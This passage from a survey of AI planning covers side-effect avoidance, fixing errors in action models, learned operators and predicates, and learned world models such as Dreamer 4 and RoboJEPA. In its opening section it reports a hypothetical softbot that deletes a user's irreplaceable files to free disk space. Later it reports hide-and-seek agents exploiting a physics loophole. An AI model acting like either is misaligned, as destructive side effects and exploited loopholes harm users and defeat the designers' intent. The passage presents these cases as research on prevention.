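*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a more damaging plan of the same kind. The planner controls a *softbot*, a software robot that acts by issuing commands to a computer's operating system. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), a reply to Brooks, Etzioni had recommended softbots as a cheaper way to study AI in a real environment than mobile robots, and the University of Washington was building one for UNIX.

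In the example, a user tells the softbot to bring disk use below 90%. The softbot does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of documents, without first copying them to tape. The scenario is imagined, but it doesn't require a fault in the planner or its list. The delete command removes files and frees space, as its description states. The user didn't specify in the goal that some files were worth keeping.

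Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. They added two primitives to a classical planner to capture part of what "harm" means:

- **dont-disturb(C)** forbids any action that makes C false where C was true at the start. It overrides the user's orders.
- **restore(C)** allows the planner to make C false along the way, but asks it to make C true again by the end. The user's orders override it.

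For the full disk, C could be "f is on tape or f is still a file", for every f. Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which is not on tape. Before adding any action to the plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint, and here it finds a conflict. It then has four possible responses:

1. *Disavow* the conflict, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex exists.
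2. *Confront* it, if the harmful effect happens only under some condition, by making sure the condition is false. This fails because deletion is unconditional.
3. *Evade* it, by making another part of C true. The planner can copy paper.tex to tape first.
4. *Refuse* the action and look for another way to free space.

To evade the conflict, the planner adds a subgoal of having paper.tex on tape. If no safe plan exists, the softbot should decline the request.

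Comparing one action with one constraint takes little computation, and the time grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. It is harder to predict how the check changes planning time. Ruling out actions leaves fewer branches to explore, which can speed up planning, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop.

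The restore primitive adds a second phase of planning. The planner first finds a way to reach the goal, then adds cleanup steps, such as compressing a file again after reading it. This works well when actions are easy to reverse, as many are in kitchens and operating systems. But if the first phase picks an action with side effects that can't be undone, the second phase fails, even if another action would have avoided them. The planner could fix this by going back and reconsidering its first choice, but it might have to search through every way of reaching the goal.

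Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the planner a full ranking of outcomes, so it could weigh a lost file against a full disk. They chose constraints because a planner that must find the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas theirs can stop at the first acceptable one. Researchers are still looking for faster methods. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) require a given condition to stay false throughout the plan, and their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to it. In a large experiment, this often worked better than discarding only the states in which the condition holds.

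All of these methods work only if someone thinks of the danger beforehand. If the author could foresee every unwanted plan, the constraints would be easy to write, but none of those plans would be a surprise. A constraint about tape copies, for example, doesn't stop the softbot from shutting down a long-running experiment because its output is filling the disk.

### Minimising side effects

A planner can instead try to limit all unrequested changes. Klassen and colleagues define a *side effect* as any change to the state that the goal did not explicitly prescribe, and look for plans with as few as possible. Their program adds a check after the goal for each remaining fact, with a penalty of one if that fact has changed. An ordinary planner that minimises the total penalty then finds the plan with the fewest side effects.

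In the Sussman anomaly, every plan has at least seven side effects by this count, such as C being on the table and A no longer being there. A plan that uses the hand for every move has exactly seven. Toppling C adds an eighth, cracked(C), so the planner chooses the hand. If the description has no predicate for cracks, both plans score seven and the planner may choose either. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using a broken vase as their example.

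The count also gives a crack no more weight than a moved block. To distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, Klassen and colleagues look at what other agents can still do afterwards. In one test, a truck that leaks oil drives across a grid to a factory. A beaver and a raccoon cannot enter oily squares, and the truck can clean at most three of them.

| What the planner minimises | Side effects | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
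|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the goal | 17 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Number of side effects | 13 | 3 of 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Number of blocked goals | Not reported | 1 of 3 | 38.0 seconds |

Reducing the number of side effects from 17 to 13 did not help the animals. The planner helped them only after the researchers listed goals the animals might have. Across all the test problems, planning to avoid side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

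Classical planning researchers had paid little attention to the problem. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, suggest that this was because the same person usually wrote both the actions and the goal. That person included only the effects that mattered for the task and knew which of them the goal had to mention. When somebody else supplies a richer description, the person setting the goal may not know that it includes "cracked". A planner given that description can at least represent the crack, which makes it possible to avoid.

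### Mistakes in the list

The softbot's list was accurate, but a planner can also exploit a mistake in its list. *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, by Havelund, Groce and colleagues, gives a deliberately small example from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A rover on another planet can drill, transmit its results and charge its battery. Drilling requires an empty data buffer and fills it. The team used Spin, a program that systematically searches a system's possible behaviour, to look for a plan that ends with a transmission. Spin found one in which the rover transmits before it has drilled anything.

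The description of transmitting required power and access to the buffer, but did not require the buffer to contain data. When the authors added this precondition, no plan was left. Drilling and transmitting use 100 units of energy. The battery started at 75 and charging added 25, but another rule required at least 10 units to remain. This second mistake had not shown up in the faulty plan, because a transmission alone needs only 30 units. With a larger battery, Spin found the intended plan to drill, charge and transmit.

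Careful authors can avoid such mistakes. Havelund and colleagues also checked the description of more than 100 types of activity that NASA used for planning on the Earth Observer 1 satellite. They searched for plans in which two instruments used the data recorder at once and found none in 2.5 billion states, although the search was not exhaustive.

On a spacecraft, trying a plan may reveal a missing precondition too late. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe carried a planner whose plans took effect with no chance for a person to step in. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, describe how engineers tested it on the ground. The planner had billions of possible inputs and outputs, and running and analysing 289 cases took six working weeks. The engineers found 51 bugs that affected the correctness of plans, but this total does not separate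 missing preconditions from other causes. The planner then showed no faults in flight.

The testers found one bug by luck. It appeared only with certain combinations of the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures and the time the probe took to turn towards an asteroid. Tests that covered every pair of chosen values had missed it.

Even standard test problems contain such errors. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) examines a rover domain in which a container should always be either full or empty. An automatic analysis could not confirm this because the "drop" action was badly written. Language models make similar mistakes when they write planning descriptions. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) reports a "put" action that did not require the robot to be holding the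 object, and notes that many such faults have no effect until a later plan uses the action.

*Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) uses bad plans to repair the list of actions. A person supplies plans that the description allows but that fail in practice, and marks the failing step in each. The program looks for the smallest set of changes to preconditions and effects that rules out those plans while keeping the good ones. This is useful after the first surprise, but someone has to recognise a plan as bad before the program can use it.

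### Boxes and ramps

A STRIPS author writes down the outcome of each action. A physics simulator's author writes general rules of motion and leaves the computer to work out the outcomes, so they are much harder to foresee.

A well-known early case is the hide-and-seek game that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They trained two teams of simulated agents by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them, and the seekers earned it when they could see a hider. The agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place. They got no reward for using the boxes and ramps around them.

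At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb in, so the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last strategy and were surprised when two more appeared.

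After 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't on the ground, and if it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. In a planner's terms, "move" lacked the precondition that the agent is on the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

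The agents learned from experience instead of searching a list of operators, so this is not classical planning. But it shows how much can follow from a few written rules. The agents had three types of action, fewer than the seven in the 1971 light-switch problem, but these act on positions, speeds and forces instead of facts such as "the robot is next to box 1". A STRIPS-style planner could have used a box to carry an agent along only if somebody had written down that boxes can do this.

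Extra detail has a similar effect in the blocks world. The original description has only one state in which all three blocks are on the table. If the author divides the table into 100 squares and records which square each block is on, that state becomes 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 states, although the hand can still only pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks. In some of these states the blocks stand in a row and form a wall, but walls appear in none of the operators.

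The proof about reachable sets still applies to the simulator. The seekers could never have tricked a hider into answering a call, however many games they played, because no rule covers speech. But within those limits, how well an author can foresee the plans depends on how detailed the rules are as well as how many there are. A short list of detailed rules can produce plans that are harder to predict than those from a long list of coarse ones.

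## How have symbolic planners been made to find new actions?

A symbolic planner can produce a plan that surprises its author, but the plan still combines actions the author wrote down. The planner can use other actions only if something extends the list. Since the 1990s, researchers have built programs that extend parts of the list automatically.

### The MacGyver problem

Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, gave this task a formal definition, which they named after a television hero of the 1980s who gets out of danger with paper clips and rubber bands. The definition uses three planning domains, one inside another:

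- The *universe* contains every state and action that any agent could perceive or carry out.
- The *world* of a type of agent is the part of the universe that its sensors and motors can deal with.
- The agent's *subdomain* is the part of that world that its current description covers.

A *MacGyver problem* is a goal that the agent can reach with the options available in its world, but not with the options represented in its subdomain.

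In one example, a towel is at location L1 and a block is at L2. A robot arm can reach for an object, grasp it, lift it, carry it somewhere and release it, and it can move the block to L3 by doing these five actions in order. The robot is then asked to get the block to L3 without touching it. Lifting is the only action that removes an object from its place, and the robot must be touching an object to lift it. By the same kind of induction as before, the block stays at L2 in every plan in which the robot never touches it.

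The robot could lay the towel over the block and push both along the surface. To find this plan, it needs a new predicate, covered(x, y), and a new action for pushing. (Strictly, "without touching" restricts the route, while the definition concerns only the final state. A fact touched(block) that no action can make false would fix this.)

Sarathy and Scheutz prove that it is decidable whether something is a MacGyver problem. The world and the subdomain both have finitely many states, so a program can search each completely. They state that the question is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Bylander's result for ordinary planning was only PSPACE because he measured a problem's size by its ground facts, and a short description with blanks can stand for exponentially many of them.

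Their proof that the question is this hard contains a slip. They take any planning problem as the subdomain and build a larger world by adding actions that lead from every state to a new goal state. The goal is always reachable in the larger world, so the result is a MacGyver problem exactly when the original problem has no plan. They claim instead that it is one exactly when the original has a plan. The theorem still holds, because a program that can tell when no plan exists can also tell when one does, by reversing its answer.

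A more serious limitation is that the universe in this definition is itself a finite classical domain. Checking whether a robot faces a MacGyver problem would therefore require a list of everything the robot could physically do, and nobody has managed to write such a list.

Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, also object that the definition includes no method for changing the robot's description. In their example, a robot has to leave a room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses a switch. The robot can push a box, but its description allows pushing only onto empty squares. It has to "somehow discover" that it can push the box onto the switch. It might discover this by pushing the box around at random, but that would take too long in a large space and would require trying moves that its description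 rules out.

Each program below supplies part of that "somehow". A classical description closes five things: facts, objects, vocabulary, actions and change. The programs differ in which of these they open.

### Looking for missing facts and objects

*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner that controlled the UNIX softbot and, unlike Shakey's planner, could include looking as a step in a plan. XII treated a missing fact as unknown unless it had evidence that its records were complete on that point.

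Those grounds came from commands such as "ls -a", which lists every file in a directory. Suppose the command finds paper.tex and proofs.tex in the directory /tex. XII records that both files are there and, separately, that this list is complete. Golden and colleagues call this *local closed-world information*. XII then infers that no other files are in /tex, while the contents of other directories remain unknown. Later actions can cancel such a statement. For example, compressing a file changes its length by an unknown amount, so XII no longer has the length of every file in that directory.

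With this information, XII could print every file in /papers without being given a list of them. It ran "ls -a" and then planned a print command for each file it found. It could also tell when further searching was pointless. In a typical file search, local closed-world information eliminated all 16 of the unnecessary "ls" commands that the softbot ran without it. On one set of 22 problems, it reduced the steps executed from 724 to 55, and the softbot finished every problem, including eight on which it had previously run out of time. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni et al., 1997) later reported a hundredfold cut in the number of actions executed.

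This method lets a planner discover new facts and objects. With an operator for looking round a room, a planner like XII could find the second copy of Ann's book in the hall. But a person wrote the "ls" operator, its predicates and all its effects. Golden and colleagues also assumed that no hidden outside event would make XII's information wrong.

### Learning operators from plans that worked

A program can also learn operators from records of what people or other programs have done. *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT* (Yang, Wu and Jiang, 2007) describes one called ARMS. In a domain about moving crates by truck, a person gives ARMS the types of object, six predicates, and five actions with the types of object each involves. The person also supplies some successful plans with their starting states and goals. ARMS fills in each action's preconditions, add list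 and delete list. It collects constraints that these lists should satisfy if the plans are to make sense, gives each constraint a weight, and then looks for the lists that satisfy constraints with the greatest total weight.

The result is a good guess, which Yang and colleagues offer as a draft for human editors. In their sample output, loading a crate into a truck adds the fact that the crate is in the truck, but also the fact that it is at the truck's current location. The driving action mentions only a truck and two places, so it cannot change any fact about the crate. After the truck left the depot, the crate would still be listed there.

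In some settings a failed plan costs too much. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, give a method that avoids such failures, provided that actions have definite outcomes and the program can observe every state completely. It begins with the most cautious description possible, in which every action requires every fact and its opposite, and has no effects. Each observed step then corrects the description:

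1. If a fact did not hold before the action, it is not a precondition.
2. If a fact holds after the action but did not hold before, it is an effect.

Any plan that a planner finds with the resulting description will work, but the planner can miss other plans that would work too. If Ann's hands are empty in every recorded walk, the program keeps "Ann's hands are empty" as a precondition of walking, and the planner cannot get her back to the hall with the book. One observation of Ann carrying something between rooms removes that precondition. Juba and colleagues recovered the true operators of twelve planning-competition domains from at most two recorded plans per domain.

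An extra precondition, like a missing effect, is a mistake that is easy to overlook. To avoid plans that fail, safe learning deliberately allows such mistakes.

Both methods can give a planner actions that its user had not thought of. If a record of Ann's household includes her brother throwing things, a program could learn an operator for throwing and combine it in new ways with those for walking and taking. But it can learn the operator only if someone has already thrown something and the record lists throwing as a named action.

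### Learning the predicates

ARMS needs a list of predicates. LOCM, the subject of *Acquisition of Object-Centred Domain Models from Planning Examples* (Cresswell, McCluskey and West, 2009), works from the names of actions and objects alone. One of its test domains is about changing a tyre, and its records include sequences like these:

- open(c1), fetch-jack(j, c1), fetch-wrench(w, c1), close(c1)
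- open(c2), fetch-wrench(w, c2), fetch-jack(j, c2), close(c2)

LOCM assumes that an object stays in the same state between one action on it and the next. Opening a container must therefore leave it in the state needed for fetching a jack, as in the first sequence, and for fetching a wrench, as in the second. From all such pairs of actions, LOCM infers that fetching either tool leaves the container's state unchanged. A third sequence, in which someone closes a container and then opens it, lets LOCM identify the container's two states. LOCM gives them names such as "container_state1", which a person would read as "open".

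The next phase works out which other objects a state has to mention, such as which container a wrench is in. This takes far more data. For the tyre domain, 125 recorded steps were enough to find the states, but learning the associations between objects took 2,327 steps, and the result still had three flaws. LOCM also leaves out facts that never change, such as which rooms adjoin, so a description of Ann's house learned in this way could let her walk between rooms that do not.

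Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, put this kind of learning on firmer ground with a program called SIFT. It guesses that a predicate exists which only certain actions affect, then tests the guess against the records. The test assumes that an effect always changes something, so two actions in a row that affect the same fact must have opposite effects on it. Take this record, in which a robot handles object o:

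pick(o, c), move(c, d), drop(o, d), pick(o, d)

Suppose that picking and dropping an object are the only actions that affect some fact about it. This guess fits the record, because each pick can make the fact true and each drop can make it false, as happens with the fact that the robot is holding the object. Now suppose that only picking affects some other fact. Two picks in a row would then need opposite effects, which is impossible for the same type of action, so SIFT rejects the guess.

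SIFT can run each test quickly. Gösgens and colleagues prove that some finite set of records is always enough to learn a description equivalent to the true one, though for some domains the records must also show when two routes lead to the same state. In 12 of 14 test domains, five random records of between 25 and 800 actions gave descriptions that passed every check on larger problems. The two failures were in domains with dead ends, where random behaviour soon gets stuck. SIFT also found correct predicates that people had not written. In the blocks world, one of these is true when two blocks are touching in a stack, whichever is on top.

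The actions in these records already have names, but a robot starts with camera images and motor commands. In the 2010s, George Konidaris and colleagues worked on building a planner's symbols from a robot's skills, so that the symbols describe when each skill can run and the state it leaves behind. According to Gösgens and colleagues, another system, Latplan, trains a network to turn each image into a set of facts and to predict how an action changes them. Its facts have no blanks that different objects can fill, so what it learns does not carry over to a different set of states, and attempts to add the blanks had not yet produced meaningful operators. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) addresses the harder task of learning actions with such blanks from images.

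Other recent systems get suggestions from a *vision-language model*, a network trained on both images and text. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), this model proposes predicates based on a recording of a robot at work. The system scores subsets of these predicates by whether they let a planner find plans similar to the successful recordings with little search, and keeps the best subset. ExoPredicator also models processes that go on without the robot, such as water heating up, so it can add new kinds of change as well as new predicates. ReSYNC, the system in *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026), adds predicates after a robot fails at something. It discards candidates that it cannot learn to recognise reliably, then uses a similar score to choose among the rest.

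A planning score gives a program that is free to invent predicates a reason to leave some out, which answers one question raised by Fodor's fridgeons. The program would drop a fridgeon predicate because it would help with no recorded task. By the same test, the program could also drop predicates that matter. If cracking a block never prevented the robot from finishing a recorded task, "cracked" would not improve the score, and the planner could not represent the damage or avoid it. Because the score favours plans like the recorded ones, the program may also drop a predicate that is useful only for a way of reaching a goal that nobody has recorded.

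### New tools and new movements

A robot that lacks a tool, such as a hammer, can sometimes make one from other objects. In *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction*, Nair and Chernova (2020) gave a robot tasks that needed one of six tools, such as a spatula or a squeegee. The robot had to make the missing tool by joining two of ten objects, one as the handle and one as the working end. There are 90 ways to do this, and only one was right in each test.

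The planner used an ordinary search, but ranked each combination of two objects by whether they had suitable shapes, whether the working end was of a suitable material, and whether the two could be attached. One spatula it made was a flat piece of plastic held in a pair of tongs. The shapes came from a depth camera and the materials from a spectrometer, which measures how an object reflects different wavelengths of light. With the ranking, the robot made an average of two or three failed attempts before it found the right combination, compared with about 46 without it. It found the right combination in 52 of 60 tests. In the other eight, sensor errors had ruled that combination out, and the robot found it after reconsidering the rejected objects by shape alone.

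This method allows for new objects, since nobody had named the spatula in advance, but not new actions. The planner's description already contained an operator for making each kind of tool, such as "join-hammer", and a table of suitable materials. The description therefore already represented all 90 combinations as options, and the method's achievement was finding the right one quickly.

Nair and Chernova describe a method by Gizzi and colleagues that does produce new actions. It cuts known actions into pieces at the points where something changes and treats each piece as an action. This is the reverse of making a macro-operator, and unlike a macro-operator, it can enlarge the set of reachable states. If "get a cup" includes opening the cupboard, splitting that action lets the planner leave the cupboard open with the cup still inside.

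*Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning* (2026) describes a robot that learns new movements to undo the effects of an action it has seen. A planner first restores as many facts as it can with the known actions. The robot then learns a movement for the remaining facts by trial and error, with a penalty for disturbing what the plan has already restored. The predicates come from a fixed list, so the robot can discover a new way to make a listed fact true but not a new kind of fact.

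In *TANDEM* (2026), when a task needs a step outside the robot's skills, such as opening a box, a vision-language model writes a "magic operator" for it and any predicate it needs, such as IsOpen. The planner includes the step in its plan, and a person carries it out by remote control when the robot reaches it. *DREAM* (2026) instead limits a language model to predicates that programmers have already implemented. If none is suitable, the system fails to produce an example of the task, which its designers prefer to producing a wrongly labelled one.

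### Having a language model write the description

In 2023, Guan and colleagues had a language model write the PDDL description of a domain, which a checking program and a person helped correct. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) describes later systems that also learn from the results of their actions in an environment. A symbolic planner still produces the plans, so they are correct as long as the description is correct.

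Language models can already translate goals into PDDL well. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal English. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. These are 2025 models, so current ones may well do better. Some errors came from ambiguous wording and others from limits in the game's description, which no translation of the goal can fix.

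Writing the operators is a bigger job, and tests differ in how much of it is already done for the model. *PDDLCoder* (2026) compares several. In Planetarium, the model gets the whole domain and writes only the objects, starting state and goal. In Text2World, it writes the domain but gets descriptions of the predicates. In PDDLCoder's own test, NL-pddlgym, it gets the names of the actions but not the predicates, preconditions or effects. Similarly, *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) starts from a text that names every action, then improves the model's draft by comparing it with known plans and landmarks. A high score on such tests shows that a model can describe an action somebody has named, but not whether it would have thought of the action itself.

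A language model could probably do more than these tests require. Its training text contains many accounts of people throwing things to each other, so if someone asked it to write operators for Ann's house, it might include throwing without being told to. The list would then draw on much of what people have written about, far more than one author is likely to think of. But the training text doesn't show whether Ann's brother is at home or can throw that far. Like Shakey's "climb on box", the new operator could be represented without being available.

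### Which parts of the list each method opens

In this table, "opens" means the program can add things of that kind itself. "Fills in" means it works out the preconditions and effects of actions that somebody has already named or performed. An empty cell means the method takes that part of the description as given.

| Method | Facts | Objects | Vocabulary | Actions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
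| Local closed-world information (XII) | Opens | Opens | | | |
| Learning operators with given predicates (ARMS, safe learning) | | | | Fills in | |
| Learning predicates as well (LOCM, SIFT, Latplan) | | | Opens | Fills in | |
| Selecting predicates by planning score (ExoPredicator, ReSYNC) | | | Opens | Fills in | Opens (ExoPredicator) |
| Building tools from parts | | Opens | | | |
| Cutting up known actions, or learning movements by trial | | | | Opens | |
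| Descriptions written by a language model | | | Opens | Fills in | |

No method in the table opens more than two of the five parts to change, and people must supply the rest. The block and towel problem requires two additions at once, the predicate "covered" and the action of pushing. ExoPredicator could propose "covered" if it had a recording of a towel lying over something. Cutting up known actions would yield a push only if one of them already included sliding an object. A language model could write both additions in a few seconds, but the robot would have to try the push to find out whether its arm can slide a block under a towel.

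## What replaces the list of actions in a learned world model?

ARMS and SIFT learn from records, but they still produce a list of operators. Most systems that researchers now call *learned world models* contain no such list. A typical one is a neural network that takes the present situation and an action and predicts what comes next. Its predictions replace the add and delete lists used in STRIPS.

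### Fitting a network to what happens next

To train such a network for a robot, engineers collect records that each contain a camera picture, the motor command that the robot then received, and the next picture. The network gets the first two and predicts the third. After each prediction, the training program measures how far it was from the real picture and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over millions of records.

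Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the result as

p<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t+1</sub>, o<sub>t+1</sub>, r<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>).

A network with weights θ takes the state s and the action a at time t and assigns probabilities to the next state, the next observation o and the reward r. The STRIPS transition rule also turns a state and an action into a next state, but it relies on lists that a person wrote for every action, whereas training sets θ. The state is usually *latent*, meaning it consists of unnamed numbers that the network computes from its observations so far.

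A program still needs a way to choose actions using the model's predictions. It can search by trying out many sequences of actions in the model and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. Or it can use the model to train a second network, the *policy*, which picks actions. The model predicts what follows each action, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, which gains experience without acting in the real world. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts these methods as planning at decision time and learning through imagination.

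MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known early example of search in a learned model. According to Zidan and colleagues, it reached superhuman performance in several difficult domains without access to their explicit rules. Its actions were still the game's moves, but its model predicted only what planning needed, such as how good a position was, and did not have to reproduce the board.

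### Practising in a predicted game

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learns by practice. *KAN-Dreamer* (2025) traces the Dreamer line back to a 2019 system called PlaNet. Dreamer 4's main test was to get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, where players dig up blocks and make tools from them. Getting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

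Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and never touched the game itself until its final test. Training had three phases:

1. **Learning to predict.** One network compresses each video frame into a smaller set of numbers. Another learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. It does so by removing noise. During training it gets noisy frames and has to restore them, so afterwards it can start from pure noise and turn it into the next frame in four steps.
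2. **Learning from the players.** Extra outputs learn to predict what the player did next and whether a task succeeded. There were 20 tasks, which Hafner and colleagues took from events already labelled in the recordings.
3. **Imagined practice.** Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next frame, the policy picks again, and so on. Another output scores the result. Training then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and less likely if they turned out worse.

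In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of games, while no earlier agent that learned only from recordings had found any. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model trained on far more data, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the model, with the network producing every frame. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, including building a wall and riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. A PDDL author would have had to write operators for placing a block, boarding a boat and many other actions. In this model, the only written actions are key presses and mouse movements, and the network learned their effects from the recordings.

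Some of those effects carried over to places where the network had been trained without key presses. Minecraft has an ordinary world of forests and deserts, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and a third region of yellow blocks and black towers. In one experiment, the model was trained on video from all three, but with the players' actions only for the ordinary world. In the other two regions, it closed 76% of the gap between a model trained without actions and one trained with all of them on one measure of image similarity, and 80% on another. Its predictions for the underworld were poor when the training data included no video of that region.

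### Searching for a robot's movements

Meta's V-JEPA 2 applied a similar idea to robots. According to *VJEPA* (2026), the network trained first on a large amount of internet video, then briefly on data that included a robot's actions. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's successor, RoboJEPA, on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions (*RoboJEPA*, 2026).

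These models predict *features*, numbers that a separate video network computes for each patch of a picture, rather than the picture itself. This makes planning much faster. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the robot version of V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan an action, while a method that generated every pixel took about four minutes.

RoboJEPA plans by search:

1. A person supplies a picture of the finished task, and the video network converts it into features z<sub>g</sub>.
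2. The program samples many sequences of H motor commands.
3. For each sequence, the model predicts the features ẑ<sub>t+H</sub> after the last command.
4. The program keeps the sequences with the smallest distance ‖ẑ<sub>t+H</sub> − z<sub>g</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats.
5. The robot starts carrying out the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

On a real robot arm, the largest version grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and put it in the right place in 27%. It had no training for these particular tasks.

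A simulated pushing test shows more clearly how the program finds the means to a goal. The arm begins and ends in the same position, and only an object on the table has to move, so comparing the arm with the goal picture gives no reason to move the arm. The program has to find that lowering the arm, pushing and coming back up will change the scene in the right way. Means-ends analysis would get "lower the arm" from the preconditions of a push operator. RoboJEPA has no preconditions, and its plan includes lowering the arm only because sequences with that step are predicted to end closer to the goal. No version succeeded until its training had used about 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, and success meant only that the object had moved towards its target.

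### Predicting outcomes in words

A world model can also predict text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a language model trained on more than 10 million records of programs using terminals, websites, phones, desktops and other software. The model gets a description of the computer's starting condition, the history so far and the latest action, and writes what the computer would show next. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts that the script will run out of memory and writes the error message. In another, the agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone and the model describes the checkout page.

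The UNIX softbot of the 1990s needed a written operator for every command it used. With this kind of model, an agent can propose any command someone could type, and the model will predict some output for it. The agent can practise on these predictions, as Dreamer 4 did. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how the model can also help when the agent is deciding what to do. It can simulate several candidate actions for the agent to choose from, or check an action the agent has already proposed.

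Ordinary language models may have some of this ability without special training. Knowing what usually happens to dropped glasses helps a model predict the next word in an account of somebody dropping one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT, a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, as evidence that predicting sequences can produce an internal representation of the world that produced them.

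### What happens to the five closures

A classical description closes facts, objects, vocabulary, actions and change. Replacing it with a learned model affects each differently.

**Facts.** In a STRIPS state, a missing fact counts as false. A latent state has no entries that could be missing. If part of a scene is out of view, Dreamer 4 generates something that fits its recent frames and its training. Its memory covers 9.6 seconds, so when a player turns away from a chest for longer than that, the model no longer has the frames that showed it and can only generate something plausible. This replaces the closed-world assumption with an assumption that unseen things are as they usually are. A learned model can also allow for McCarthy's bridge, which appears in none of Amarel's 32 states. A picture can contain a bridge, so a model that samples several futures could show one in some of them. RoboJEPA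 makes only one prediction for each sequence, so it can't represent both a future with a bridge and one without. *VJEPA* proposes a version that can, though *From Generation to Simulation* reports that researchers had tried it only on toy problems.

Nobody has to name the objects for a learned world model. If the picture shows a second copy of Ann's book lying in the hall, that copy can affect the prediction even if no one thought of it beforehand. An object outside the picture is missing from the plan, as an unnamed object was in STRIPS, unless the model fills it in.

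**Vocabulary.** A classical planner describes the three-block world with 16 facts. RoboJEPA divides a picture of 240 by 320 pixels into 300 patches and describes each patch with 1,664 numbers, or about half a million in all. If lighting a room or cracking a block changes the picture enough, some of those numbers will change. A person can also set a picture of a lit study as a goal, even when there is no word for "lit". But a picture cannot show that a file has a backup, and Dreamer 4's goals still came from a written list of 20.

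The list of actions stays closed, but its entries become much smaller. Dreamer 4 acts 20 times a second, and each time it can press any combination of 23 keys and make one of 121 mouse movements, which allows about a billion different actions. On an ordinary keyboard, ten presses on 50 keys allow 50<sup>10</sup> sequences, or about 10<sup>17</sup>. Most are gibberish, but some are working commands, such as one that deletes a file with a short name. Listing the 50 keys covers all of these commands, so no one has to think of each kind of command, as a PDDL author does.

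Checking 10<sup>17</sup> sequences at a million a second would take about 3,000 years, so a fine-grained list can represent a means that no search will find. Programs have to start from something better than random typing. Dreamer 4's policy began by imitating people, and a penalty during imagined practice kept it close to that imitation. This helped it find useful behaviour but also favoured means that people had already used.

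A system is still limited by its physical outputs. A robot with only an arm cannot ask Ann's brother to throw the book. It could ask him if it had a loudspeaker, or send him a message if it had a keyboard, even though nobody had written an operator for asking.

The network learns how things change from whatever came next in its records, including what other people, animals and gravity did. If it could predict far enough ahead, a model trained on video of Ann's house might predict that her brother will bring the book down at dinner, and waiting would then be a possible plan. But the network also lacks the STRIPS assumption that anything an action's description doesn't mention stays the same, so it has to learn that a wall stays where it is when a player puts down a block. In the tests by Hafner and colleagues, an earlier Minecraft model had not learned this well, and after a player placed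 a few blocks it added large structures that nobody had built.

### Toppling a tower without an operator

In the three-block world, a planner could topple a tower only if someone had written an operator for toppling it. A robot arm that plans as RoboJEPA does might face the same tower, with a picture of the three blocks lying separately on the table as its goal.

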